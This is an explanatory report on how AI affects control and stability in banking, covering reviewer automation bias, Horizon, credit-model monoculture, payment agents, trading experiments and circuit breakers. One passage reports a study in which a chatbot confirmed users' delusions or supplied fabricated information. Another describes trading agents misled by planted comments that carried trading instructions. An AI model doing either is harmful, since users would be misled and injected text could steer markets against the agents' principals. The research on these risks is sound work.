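Suppose a bank's AI system makes 10,000 decisions and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer overturns half of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. She is a good judge by ordinary standards, since she is 25 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. She corrects 50 of the 100 errors, but she also overturns 198 of the 9,900 correct decisions. The bank ends up with 248 wrong decisions instead of the 100 it would have had without her.

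The reviewer has overridden the system 248 times and been wrong in 198 of them, so if anyone checks those overrides, she will hear four times out of five that she should have left the decision alone. Lending may discourage her even more. When she refuses a loan that the system approved, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have defaulted, so her correct refusals go unnoticed, while the good customers she turned away complain. If she approves every decision the system makes, she will be right 99% of the time and finish sooner.

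An error count leaves out how much each error costs. With these numbers, and leaving aside the reviewer's salary, review reduces the bank's losses if letting a wrong decision through costs more than about four times as much as reversing a right one (198 ÷ 50). The difference can easily be that large for loans, because a default may lose the bank most of what it lent, while turning away a good borrower loses only the profit on the loan. So the bank may want her to keep overriding decisions even though she is usually wrong when she does. It would have to tell her so, and judge her by the money she saves rather than by how often she is right.

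Her habits matter most if the system gets worse. The table keeps her skill the same and changes only the system's error rate.

| | 1% of decisions wrong | 10% of decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions without review | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors she catches | 50 | 500 |
| Correct decisions she reverses | 198 | 180 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 248 | 680 |
| Share of her overrides that are right | 20% | 74% |

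Review starts to reduce the number of errors once the system is wrong in about 3.8% of cases, and at 10% it prevents almost a third of them. These figures assume that the reviewer overturns half of the system's wrong decisions. But if she has spent three years learning that the system is nearly always right, she won't overturn that many by the time its error rate rises. This is another wrong-way risk, because she will have lost the habit of using her judgement when the bank needs it most.

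### An institution that believed its computer

A whole organisation can reason the same way, even without AI. In 1999 the UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. The subpostmasters who ran the branches were mostly self-employed and had to cover any shortfall in their accounts themselves. Bugs in Horizon made it report shortfalls that didn't exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that involved Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

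Many subpostmasters knew that they had taken nothing, but they couldn't see the records that would have explained a shortfall, and they had no authority to correct it. Post Office managers had that authority, but admitting a fault would have cast doubt on earlier convictions and on the system that every branch relied on. The courts might have been an independent check, but English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants had little way of getting any.

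The Post Office also dealt with the reports one at a time, and its helpline staff told some callers that nobody else was having the problem. If a system is nearly always right, a single complaint looks like a mistake or a lie, just as most of the reviewer's overrides were mistakes. Only someone who put the complaints together could have seen a pattern. Eventually 555 claimants combined theirs by suing as a group, and in 2019 the High Court found in Bates v Post Office that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. In 2024 Parliament passed laws that quashed most of the remaining convictions.

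Automation bias only partly explains what happened, because the Post Office also failed to disclose evidence that would have helped the defendants. Horizon was easier to investigate than many AI systems would be, because its faults were ordinary bugs that experts could trace once they had Fujitsu's records. Even so, a court did not establish that the computer had been wrong until about 20 years after the first installations.

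### What people hand over to chatbots

Nobody makes people defer to a chatbot at home, so personal use gives some idea of how readily they give up their own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

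Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%). In some of these cases, users asked the AI what to say to a partner, sent its text word for word and later regretted it.

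This provides little direct evidence about banks or mines. A loan officer applies her employer's criteria, so she can routinely follow a system's advice without going against her own values. The technical work in the sample, which is closer to what firms do with AI, had the lowest rates.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as moderate or severe. Staff may have the same preference. If so, a company that chooses its AI system by asking them which one they like best could end up with the one they question least. Sharma and colleagues suggest another way that effects on individuals could spread to institutions. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win business while producing work that doesn't reflect their human members' values, much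 of the economy could drift away from what people want. The study doesn't test this, and data from consumer chats could hardly do so.

### Keeping approval for selected decisions

Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her speech *Agents of change* on 30 June that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". She was discussing agents that trade in markets and make payments for consumers, and thought they may need more sophisticated governance. Participants at the Bank's roundtables had already questioned relying on a human in the loop. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a concern that this approach may come under strain as firms move agents from the back office to market-facing work.

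Arithmetic supports Breeden. If agents make 10,000 payments an hour and each takes 30 seconds to check, the bank needs about 83 people checking without a break. Most of the payments will be correct, so these people will learn what the reviewer in the example learned.

Approval works better when the reviewer sees fewer, well-chosen decisions. Suppose the bank can flag 500 of the 10,000 decisions as doubtful, and these include 60 of the 100 errors. With the same accuracy as before, the reviewer catches 30 of them and reverses about nine correct decisions. The bank's errors fall from 100 to 79, whereas reviewing every decision raised them to 248, and more than three quarters of her overrides are now right. She also has 20 times as long for each file, which should improve her judgement.

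Sterz and colleagues describe one way of choosing which cases a person should decide. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person picks among them. This has made the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. The method also fits a case study of credit lending in which HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, found human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

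The other 9,500 decisions still contain 40 errors that nobody will review. The system doesn't flag the mistakes it is confident about, and those may be the ones that matter most. The bank therefore has to send reviewers both the doubtful decisions and any that would be very costly or hard to undo, however confident the system is. It can also slip applications it knows are bad into the reviewers' queue. The reviewers then find out quickly whether they were right, and the bank learns how many bad loans they stop.

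## What can a bank lose control of when AI handles loans, cash and payments?

Banks discover an AI system's mistakes at different speeds. A bad loan may take years to default, while a shortage of cash shows up the same afternoon. If a customer's shopping agent buys the wrong thing, the bank may never learn that the payment was a mistake.

### Loans and shared mistakes

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes the use of AI in managing credit risk as in its infancy overall. But some lenders already use AI to screen and score applications, set interest rates and estimate future losses. They often use gradient-boosted decision trees, an established kind of AI that combines many simple rules learned from data on past borrowers.

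A loan officer can see the application, the score and often a ranking of the factors that matter most to the model. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 72% of firms using AI produced such rankings. But she can't tell from a single file whether the model is wrong about a whole group of borrowers. For example, a model trained on data from years of low interest rates may underestimate how many restaurants will default when rates rise, even though each restaurant's file looks fine.

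If one bank's AI model underestimated the risk of its loans, the result would be an ordinary loss. The Bank of England is more concerned that many banks could build their models from the same open-source components or data. An unnoticed error could then lead them all to underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply. When the loans went bad, several large banks would lose money at the same time and might cut lending to everyone else. The Bank compares this with the 2008 financial crisis, when collective mispricing of risk helped fuel a debt bubble.

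Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance of using a credit model with a serious flaw. If they built their models separately, the chance that five or more banks have a flaw at once is about 1 in 16,000. If they all use the same model, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all ten have the flaw. The average number of banks with a flaw is the same in both cases.

A shared model also removes a warning sign. If only one bank charges restaurants too little for loans, restaurants flock to it, and its managers can ask why their rivals charge more. But no bank looks unusual when all ten make the same mistake. An applicant whom one bank wrongly rejects can also no longer expect a different answer from the next.

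Banks can also make similar mistakes when they use different models. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use the term "risk monoculture" for a common view of risk that leads different institutions to similar decisions. They note that banks buy data from the same few vendors, and that regulations also push them towards common data. Banks made similar mistakes before AI, in the 2008 financial crisis. AI could make the problem worse by making their judgements more alike, but the argument that it will is so far mostly theoretical.

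### Cash and the BIS experiment

Banks send each other large payments through real-time gross settlement systems, such as CHAPS in the UK and Fedwire in the United States, which settle each payment individually. To pay, a bank needs money in the system. It can get this from the central bank by pledging assets, at a cost. It can reduce that cost by waiting for other banks to pay it and using what arrives, but its own payments may then be late. A cash manager therefore decides how much money to start the day with and how quickly to send payments.

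Simple programs with fixed rules already handle many small, non-urgent payments. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a general-purpose AI could make some of the harder choices. They gave OpenAI's o3 model three written scenarios without training it for the job, and ran each one ten times.

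| Scenario | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may come next period. | Hold both payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next period. | Send the $1, hold the $2 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must choose how much money to start with, at a cost of 1.5%, given likely payments in and out over the day. | Start with $5 | 8 of 10 |

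Aldasoro and Desai conclude that AI agents could automate routine cash management. The model's answers were consistent and cautious, but not necessarily right. In the first scenario, it held both small payments in all ten runs even when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5%. Holding them delays $2 for certain to avoid a 0.5% chance of delaying an urgent $10 payment. This is worthwhile only if delaying an urgent dollar costs at least 40 times as much as delaying an ordinary one, and the prompt included no delay costs.

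In the second scenario, the model could have sent the $2 payment instead of the $1 payment at no extra risk. With either choice, the bank can cover the urgent payment if the expected $2 arrives and falls short if it doesn't. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the model's choice wasn't fully optimal.

In the third scenario, the model sensibly recommended starting with $5 but miscalculated the chance of having to borrow. It arrived at 0.045% because it counted only the case where two expected payments both fail to arrive. But the bank would need both of them to cover an urgent payment that was 90% likely. Each had a 99% chance of arriving, so the chance of falling short was about 1.8%, or 40 times the model's figure. A cash manager who saw a sensible recommendation would have little reason to check the calculation.

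Aldasoro and Desai also gave an agent an online form of similar problems to fill in by itself. Some questions described a client who usually sent $1 million to $5 million and now wanted several transfers of $50 million. The agent tended to ask a person for help with these cases, as a bank would want.

The scenarios were much simpler than a real cash manager's day, and the experiment didn't compare the model with human cash managers. Newer models may well make fewer arithmetic errors. A bigger limitation is that each test involved only one bank, but one bank's outgoing payment is another's incoming payment. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $10, B owes Bank C $10 and C owes A $10. If A pays first, the same $10 can settle all three debts and return to A. But if each bank has a cautious agent that holds its $10 in case something urgent comes up, none pays.

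The tests considered only the costs to the agent's own bank. In *From prompts to payments*, Aldasoro and Desai recommend simulating many agents together before any system-wide use. They would start with low-risk work, such as queues of non-urgent payments, and keep people firmly in the loop.

A cash manager can watch the balance and the payment queue all day, so he will notice many problems far sooner than a loan officer. But he generally can't recall a payment after it has settled, and he can't easily tell whether other banks are paying late because they are short of money or because their AI agents are as careful as his.

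### Agents that shop and pay for customers

Breeden said in June 2026 that consumers had so far mainly used AI agents for recommendations and still made the purchases themselves. Technology companies, payment systems and merchants were working to automate the purchase too, so that a customer could ask an agent to "refill my fridge". The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also considers such payments experimental, according to Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026).

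When people shop online, they usually consent to one payment at a time, after seeing the shop and the price. An agent that shops while its owner is asleep needs her consent in advance. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, allows for both. If the customer is present, she digitally signs the finished basket. Otherwise, she signs an instruction beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price. Her signature on the instruction is evidence that she gave it, but not that the agent understood it.

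A customer who lets an AI agent spend up to £100 a week on groceries authorises up to £5,200 a year with one approval. A direct debit to her electricity company also covers many payments, but she knows who will receive them, whereas a shopping agent may choose the shop, the goods and the price. A spending limit caps her loss but doesn't prevent bad purchases within it.

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to buy printer ink, and it spends £90 on cartridges that don't fit. The bank received a valid authorisation, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. UK law generally requires banks to refund payments that customers didn't authorise. Customers generally bear the loss from payments they did authorise, apart from special protections such as those for fraud. This purchase is hard to classify because the customer authorised the agent but would never have approved the cartridges.

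Breeden lists consent to multiple transactions and liability for mistaken payments among the biggest issues for regulation and industry standards. The UK finance ministry plans to consult on how payment rules should change. Legal 500 reports that the FCA will also work with industry and AI developers on a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. Until the rules are clear, customers are likely to bear the losses from many small mistakes, since they have to notice them and complain.

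Her bank can see the shop and the amount but not necessarily what she told the agent, so it may be unable to tell a mistake from an unusual choice. Fraud is also harder to detect, because a bank that looks for unusual purchases would first have to learn what is normal for the agent.

The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites the IMF's concern that AI systems are probabilistic, while payment systems usually need predictable outcomes. If AI agents made 10 million purchases a day and got 99.9% of them right, they would make 10,000 mistakes a day. Banks could probably handle these if they were scattered. But a faulty update to a popular agent could produce a million similar mistakes in one evening, and banks might have to pay refunds before they could recover the money from shops. The report says agents raise questions about the cash needed for failed, disputed or reversed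 payments.

### Wrong-way risk

A bank will usually let an AI system handle large loans or payments only after it has done smaller jobs well. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the danger comes from this process, which they compare to the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they can't do.

Competition makes it hard for a bank to reserve its most important decisions for people. If the bank hands them to an AI system and a crisis then differs from anything in the system's training data, the system will be making those decisions in the conditions where it is least reliable.

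This argument depends on crises being unlike one another. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges arising from artificial intelligence*, think crises almost have to differ, because regulators act to prevent a repeat of the last one and the next tends to start where regulators aren't looking. The data that would reveal it may not exist. Before 2008, nobody had collected the necessary data, and authorities couldn't legally combine much of what did exist. Past data also can't show how future politicians, central bankers and bank executives will react.

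Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide £10 million of loans in the first year, and the system misjudges 1% of them by value. After seven good years, the system decides £1 billion of loans. A crisis then raises the share it misjudges to 10%. The value of misjudged loans has grown a thousandfold, from £100,000 to £100 million. The crisis accounts for a factor of ten, and the bank's decision to hand over more loans accounts for a factor of a hundred. The bank can choose how much of its lending depends on the system before a crisis comes.

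People also fail in crises, as bankers and regulators did in 2008. The argument shows that an AI system becomes less reliable in a crisis, but not that it becomes less reliable than people. Danielsson and Uthemann claim only that AI has no intrinsic advantage over human supervisors at preventing crises. They also cite research suggesting that AI can be better at predicting crises, but they doubt that this extends to unprecedented ones.

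Wrong-way risk gives a bank a reason to keep its credit staff, though it doesn't by itself show that the bank should prefer them to its AI system. Ten loan officers may disagree about an unfamiliar borrower, which at least alerts the bank that the case is difficult, while ten copies of a model are likely to make the same mistake. And a bank that let its credit staff go during the good years can't return the decisions to people, even if it realises that the system is failing.

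Another reply is that newer AI models can reason about unfamiliar cases. In the BIS experiment, o3 managed cash cautiously without special training, while earlier researchers had to train agents extensively in a simulated payment system before they behaved this way. Danielsson and Uthemann write that neural networks, however sophisticated, can't learn something that isn't in their data, which is too strong if it means that AI can't cope with a new situation. But o3's prompts supplied most of the probabilities it needed, and in a crisis nobody knows the chance that another bank will pay. Better reasoning helps a bank use what it knows, but it can't supply missing facts, and people don't have those facts either.

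This reply also applies less to the models that score loans. Gradient-boosted models made up 32% of all AI uses in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, more than any other type. They apply patterns from past borrowers rather than reasoning about a new kind, so Danielsson and Uthemann's argument fits them well. The argument is weaker for AI agents that can reason, but a bank deciding how much to delegate to those agents still has little evidence beyond their record in ordinary times.

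### Dependence on a few suppliers

In a crisis, many banks could rely on AI from the same few companies. The Bank of England's 2024 survey asked firms to list their top three outside providers of cloud computing, models and data. The three most common providers in each category accounted for 73% of those named for cloud computing, 44% for models (up from 18% in 2022) and 33% for data. In the 2026 survey, the three largest accounted for 79% of relationships with cloud and computing providers and 54% of those with model providers, according to Lewis Silkin. The surveys covered different groups of firms, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

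These figures show how often firms name the same suppliers. They are not market shares, and they don't show how much would stop working if a supplier failed, because a bank can name a cloud company that runs all its payments or only one chatbot. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important in 2026, which is a more direct sign of dependence.

A bank often can't inspect the AI it buys. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 46% of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because it came from outside suppliers. According to the Bank's summary of its roundtables in late 2025, participants thought it was no longer workable to trace how increasingly complex models turn inputs into outputs. Banks can still test what a model does, but the results are useful only until the model changes.

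Members of the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium noted in February 2026 that suppliers often make changes at short notice and that firms have limited control over them. A bank that tested its lending system in January could be using a different model in March without having decided to switch.

Replacing a supplier may take longer than a bank can wait. Lewis Silkin reports that firms rated many cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested plans for leaving. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the bank would have to repeat its tests. Other banks may need help at the same time. In July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike caused computer outages around the world, including at banks and payment services. The Bank of England warns that if customer services came to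 depend heavily on a few outside models, an outage could leave many firms unable to make urgent payments.

A second supplier helps less if it depends on the same cloud company as the first, and a bank might not know that it does. Suppose the bank uses two models, one from each supplier, and each is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time. If half of each model's outages come from a shared cloud service, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, about 50 times as often.

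A bank could instead run an open-source model on its own computers, which would let it examine the model more closely and decide when to update it. Danielsson and Uthemann, discussing the same choice for central banks, expect such models to offer more transparency and control than commercial ones but probably to be less capable. If many banks chose the same model, they would also share its flaws.

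UK regulators gained powers in 2023 to oversee suppliers that are critical to the financial system. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under these rules before the end of the year. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that shared technologies and providers are connecting financial firms more closely. It adds that recent incidents have shown how hard AI agents are to control.

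Even turning off a faulty system can cause harm. Some members of the Bank of England's consortium worried that a kill switch could also impede payments across the financial system. A bank can use such a switch safely only if it has another way to make the payments.

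## Could AI traders start a financial crisis before people can step in?

Simple trading programs have already moved markets faster than people could react. In the United States in 2010, an automatic five-second pause in trading helped end a crash. In 2012, staff at a broker without such a safeguard took 45 minutes to stop a program that was losing about $10 million a minute.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

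On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The US stock market regulator, the SEC, and the futures regulator, the CFTC, investigated this "flash crash" together. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4 billion. The firm set the program to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the contracts sold. The firm had handled an earlier sale of the same size partly by hand, and that sale took more than five hours.

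A volume target is dangerous in a panic. If frightened traders buy and sell twice as much among themselves, the program sells twice as fast, even if no new buyers have arrived. The official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), found that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. The program kept selling until 2:51, after the fall had ended, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

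Buyers also disappeared from the market for individual shares, and some trades went through at a penny or $100,000 per share. SIFMA (2020), which represents US securities firms, explains that dealers had posted these prices as placeholders to meet a duty to quote, without intending to trade at them. People were too slow to prevent such trades, but the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 that were at least 60% away from pre-crash prices.

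Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, couldn't undo most of the losses its trading software caused on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that no longer detected when an order was complete. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and the company lost over $460 million.

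Its staff received 97 e-mails from the system about the error before the market opened, but they didn't usually read messages of that kind. After the opening, managers saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. The engineers then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to make the same error.

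Knight Capital's managers had the authority to disconnect the system, but they had no explanation of what it was doing and no clear guidance on when to shut it down. A five-second pause wouldn't have helped much, because the program would have carried on afterwards, but a hard limit on the firm's total position would have helped.

Neither event became a financial crisis. Share prices recovered the same afternoon in 2010, and Knight took most of the losses in 2012. A crisis usually requires banks and investors to pull out their money because they expect others to do the same.

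### A model of when to run

Danielsson and Uthemann use a mathematical model of such a run to work out how AI might change it. In the model, each investor either runs, by selling and withdrawing money, or stays. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ, which represents the strength of the financial system.

An investor who stays pays c, which might be the interest on money borrowed to buy the investment, and receives a larger amount, b, if there is no crisis. An investor who runs pays and receives nothing.

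| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | −c | b − c |

Nobody knows θ exactly. Each investor has her own rough estimate and runs if it is below some cut-off. The model's threshold comes from the investor whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off, which makes her indifferent between running and staying. She knows that everyone with a lower estimate will run, but she doesn't know how her estimate ranks among the others, so she considers every share of runners between 0 and 100% equally likely.

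θ* is the strength at which the system only just fails. She then sees a probability of θ* that the fraction of investors who run will be below θ*. Staying therefore earns her b with probability θ* and costs her c for certain. Because she is undecided, her expected gain from staying must equal its cost, so θ*b − c = 0 and θ* = c/b.

If holding an investment costs £1 and pays £2, the ratio of cost to benefit (c/b) is 0.5. Any system that can't survive half its investors leaving will then have a crisis. That includes a system that could have survived 45% of them leaving, even though everyone would have made money if they had all stayed.

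AI enters the model through its speed. A person who tries to run succeeds with probability p, perhaps because prices collapse before her order goes through, and if she fails she gets the same result as if she had stayed. An AI investor always succeeds. If AI makes up a share μ of investors and everybody tries to leave, the share who get out is (1 − μ)p + μ. The number who leave can now be anywhere between zero and that maximum, and the same balancing gives

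θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ].

With c/b at 0.5 and p at 0.6, the threshold rises as AI replaces people:

| Share of AI investors (μ) | Largest share who can get out | Threshold for a crisis (θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |

A system that could withstand 35% of its investors leaving is safe when they are all people, but not when half of them are AI. The whole effect comes from the difference in speed. If people got out as reliably as AI, p would be 1 and the threshold would be 0.50 whatever the share of AI. A rule that slowed AI down to p = 0.6 would bring the threshold back to 0.30. People's slowness protects the system in this model because a run does less damage when fewer investors get out in time.

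### Sharper signals and shared data

AI may also give investors better estimates of how strong the system is. This doesn't change the threshold θ*, but fewer investors run needlessly when the system's strength is above it, and more run when it is below. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and estimates can be wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction. If the true strength is 0.6, a quarter of investors will get an estimate below 0.5 and run. If it is 0.4, three quarters will run. If AI cuts the largest possible error to 0.05, nobody runs at 0.6 and everybody runs at 0.4.

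Shared data has a different effect, because AI systems that learn from the same sources can each predict fairly well what the others believe. In the extreme case, everyone knows that the system can withstand exactly 40% of investors leaving. Staying earns £1 if the rest stay and loses £1 if they run, so each investor does what it expects the rest to do. Either expectation is self-fulfilling if they all share it, and c/b no longer determines whether there is a run. A false rumour could be enough to start one, and Danielsson and Uthemann warn that even a small amount of coordinated misinformation might do so.

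So it matters whether AI gives a bank better information of its own or the same information as its rivals. The model can't show which will dominate, because both are assumptions about what AI does.

Several other assumptions make the model's crises simpler than real ones. All investors face the same costs and rewards, and they choose only once. Nobody profits by buying while others sell. AI investors always get out, even if they all try at once, although in a real market each seller needs a buyer. The model also leaves out ways AI could make the system stronger, such as spotting a bank's weaknesses in time to fix them.

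The model also doesn't measure time. It represents speed only as a better chance of escape, so it can show that more AI makes a crisis more likely but not how long one would take. In a separate argument, Danielsson and Uthemann expect that a crisis which once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. The first firm to sell gets a better price and the last may go bankrupt, so every firm wants to act before its rivals, and AI can analyse a shock and trade on it very quickly.

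### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Herding means following other people's trades instead of one's own information, and it helps to inflate bubbles. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether AI agents herd. They repeated an experiment previously run with 32 finance professionals in London, this time using four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

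The traders take turns to buy or sell an asset that will be worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. In one version of the game, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders do best to follow their own hints. The AI agents did so in 61% of their decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In the other version, the price adjusts too slowly, so traders can sometimes do better by following the crowd. In this version, the agents followed their own hints 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals.

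The agents' independence was partly a mistake. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, they worked out the asset's value from their own hint alone. One agent bought at 15.52 despite a bad hint, reasoning that the asset still had a 30% chance of being worth 100. But four of the previous six traders had sold, which suggested that they had received bad hints too.

Hansen and Lee then told the agents when following the crowd would be most profitable. In the version with the slow price, the agents herded in 47% of their decisions, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A bank would want its trading agent to make as much money as possible, so it might train away the habit that made the agents look safe in the first test. This would be harder for the bank than for the researchers, because in a real market nobody can tell the agent when the crowd is right.

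The agents were also sensitive to labels. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, one of the four models got every trade backwards. The most advanced model wasn't affected, so this weakness may disappear as AI improves.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents that traded with one another over 30 rounds. In each market, 20 copies of one model traded a share worth exactly 14, a value they could calculate from the share's dividends and the interest rate. People are known to create large bubbles in this game. The average price in 19 human markets typically missed the true value by about 21, compared with about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

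Markets of Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 agents did produce bubbles, though with typical errors of only about 4 and 5, and so did one of three markets with a mixture of models. Henning and colleagues also found that the AI agents' strategies varied less than people's. Similar strategies do little harm when everyone can calculate what a share is worth, but traders usually can't do that in a crisis.

### How traders can act alike without copying

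Traders who never watch one another may still sell at the same time if they interpret the news the same way. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations. They divided each model's trading into the part that responded to a gap between the price and the asset's true value, and the rest. They wanted to know whether the rest was similar across models, since it can push prices away from the true value.

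More capable models behaved more alike. Coming from the same company had no clear effect on similarity, so two advanced models from rival companies could resemble each other more than two weaker models from one company. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would be.

Similar behaviour limits what a market gains from variety. If the remaining behaviour of each model has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ with that of the others, the variance of the average of N models is

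(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as the number of models grows, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. Eight unrelated models would reduce the variance to about 0.003, while eight models as similar as these reduce it only to about 0.011, and adding more could not take it below 0.010.

They then simulated a market in which AI agents gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the agents had an accurate signal of that value, the price followed it more closely as they replaced more of the random traders. Acting alike helped here because the agents were all correcting the same error.

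In another test, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the value signal was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the price was five to seven times further from the true value than when all the traders were random. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction 42% of the time. All three models had traded in the right direction every time when the comments were neutral.

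The false comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the agents were partly following those instructions. The random traders couldn't read the comments. The test shows that a false story can do great harm if every agent acts on it, but it doesn't show that AI agents are easier to fool than human traders.

These findings are compatible. Hansen and Lee's agents did not follow other traders, while the agents of Ross and colleagues acted alike because they had read the same thing. A market of such traders might have fewer bubbles caused by people copying each other, but be more exposed to a mistake that all the traders make at once. Danielsson and Uthemann similarly predict calmer markets from day to day but worse extremes. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) also argues that the variety of agents matters more to a market than how intelligent each one is.

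However, a variety of AI models may be the wrong kind of variety to prevent market-wide selling. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI advisers that manage savings for many clients, using 33 years of US share returns. Spreading the clients over more AI companies had almost no effect on the worst market-wide selling. Similar opinions mostly led the advisers to move money from one share to another. Automatic rules, such as one that halves a client's investments after a 15% loss, made them sell shares of all kinds at the same time.

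Portfolio insurance worked much the same way in October 1987, when investors had $60–90 billion under formulas that sold as prices fell. When Kohli varied the advisers' rules, spread their trades over several days and capped their share of trading, the worst losses from selling fell by 63%. If this is right, a regulator should worry less about how many banks use the same model than about how many have set it to sell at the same point. But the result comes from one simulation and depends on how its advisers turn opinions into trades.

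### What simulations leave out

None of the three laboratory experiments tested a run. Hansen and Lee's traders could always buy or sell at the posted price, and none of the experiments included lenders who could demand their money back. The experiments therefore show how AI agents value an asset, but not whether the agents would run because they expect others to, which is the behavior that matters in Danielsson and Uthemann's model.

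The tests also leave out much of the setting in which a real trading agent would work. A bank would give its agent limits, its own data and perhaps a human supervisor, and rivals would learn to exploit its habits. Most of the models tested are now old. The finding that capable models act more alike suggests that newer ones could behave differently as a group from the ones tested, even if each is a better trader.

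The experiments also don't show how much AI agents actually trade. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. In the run-or-stay model, μ is probably still small.

Central banks are now building their own simulation. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will put AI agents in charge of investment portfolios in an artificial market. It will compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, and study how the agents interpret information, divide up their money and respond to constraints over time. The central banks also want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike.

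That could help separate the explanations above. If agents with different instructions sell together after the same news, the models or the data are probably responsible, but the limits are the more likely cause if the agents stop selling together when their limits differ. The project studies how agents allocate portfolios, so its results may apply less to a bank run unless the constraints include lenders who can withdraw.

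### Stopping the market for a while

Circuit breakers are rules that halt trading after a large price move. Under US market-wide rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, it stops for the rest of the day. None of the market-wide breakers tripped during the 2010 flash crash, as Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes, but a fall of that size would cross today's 7% threshold.

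Individual shares have their own safeguard. After the flash crash, regulators introduced a five-minute trading halt for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. The rule halted shares in large companies too often, sometimes because of a single mistaken trade, according to a presentation at the Jacobs Levy Center (2023). From 2013, exchanges replaced it with price bands, which block trades more than a set percentage above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For many shares, the limit is 5% or 10%.

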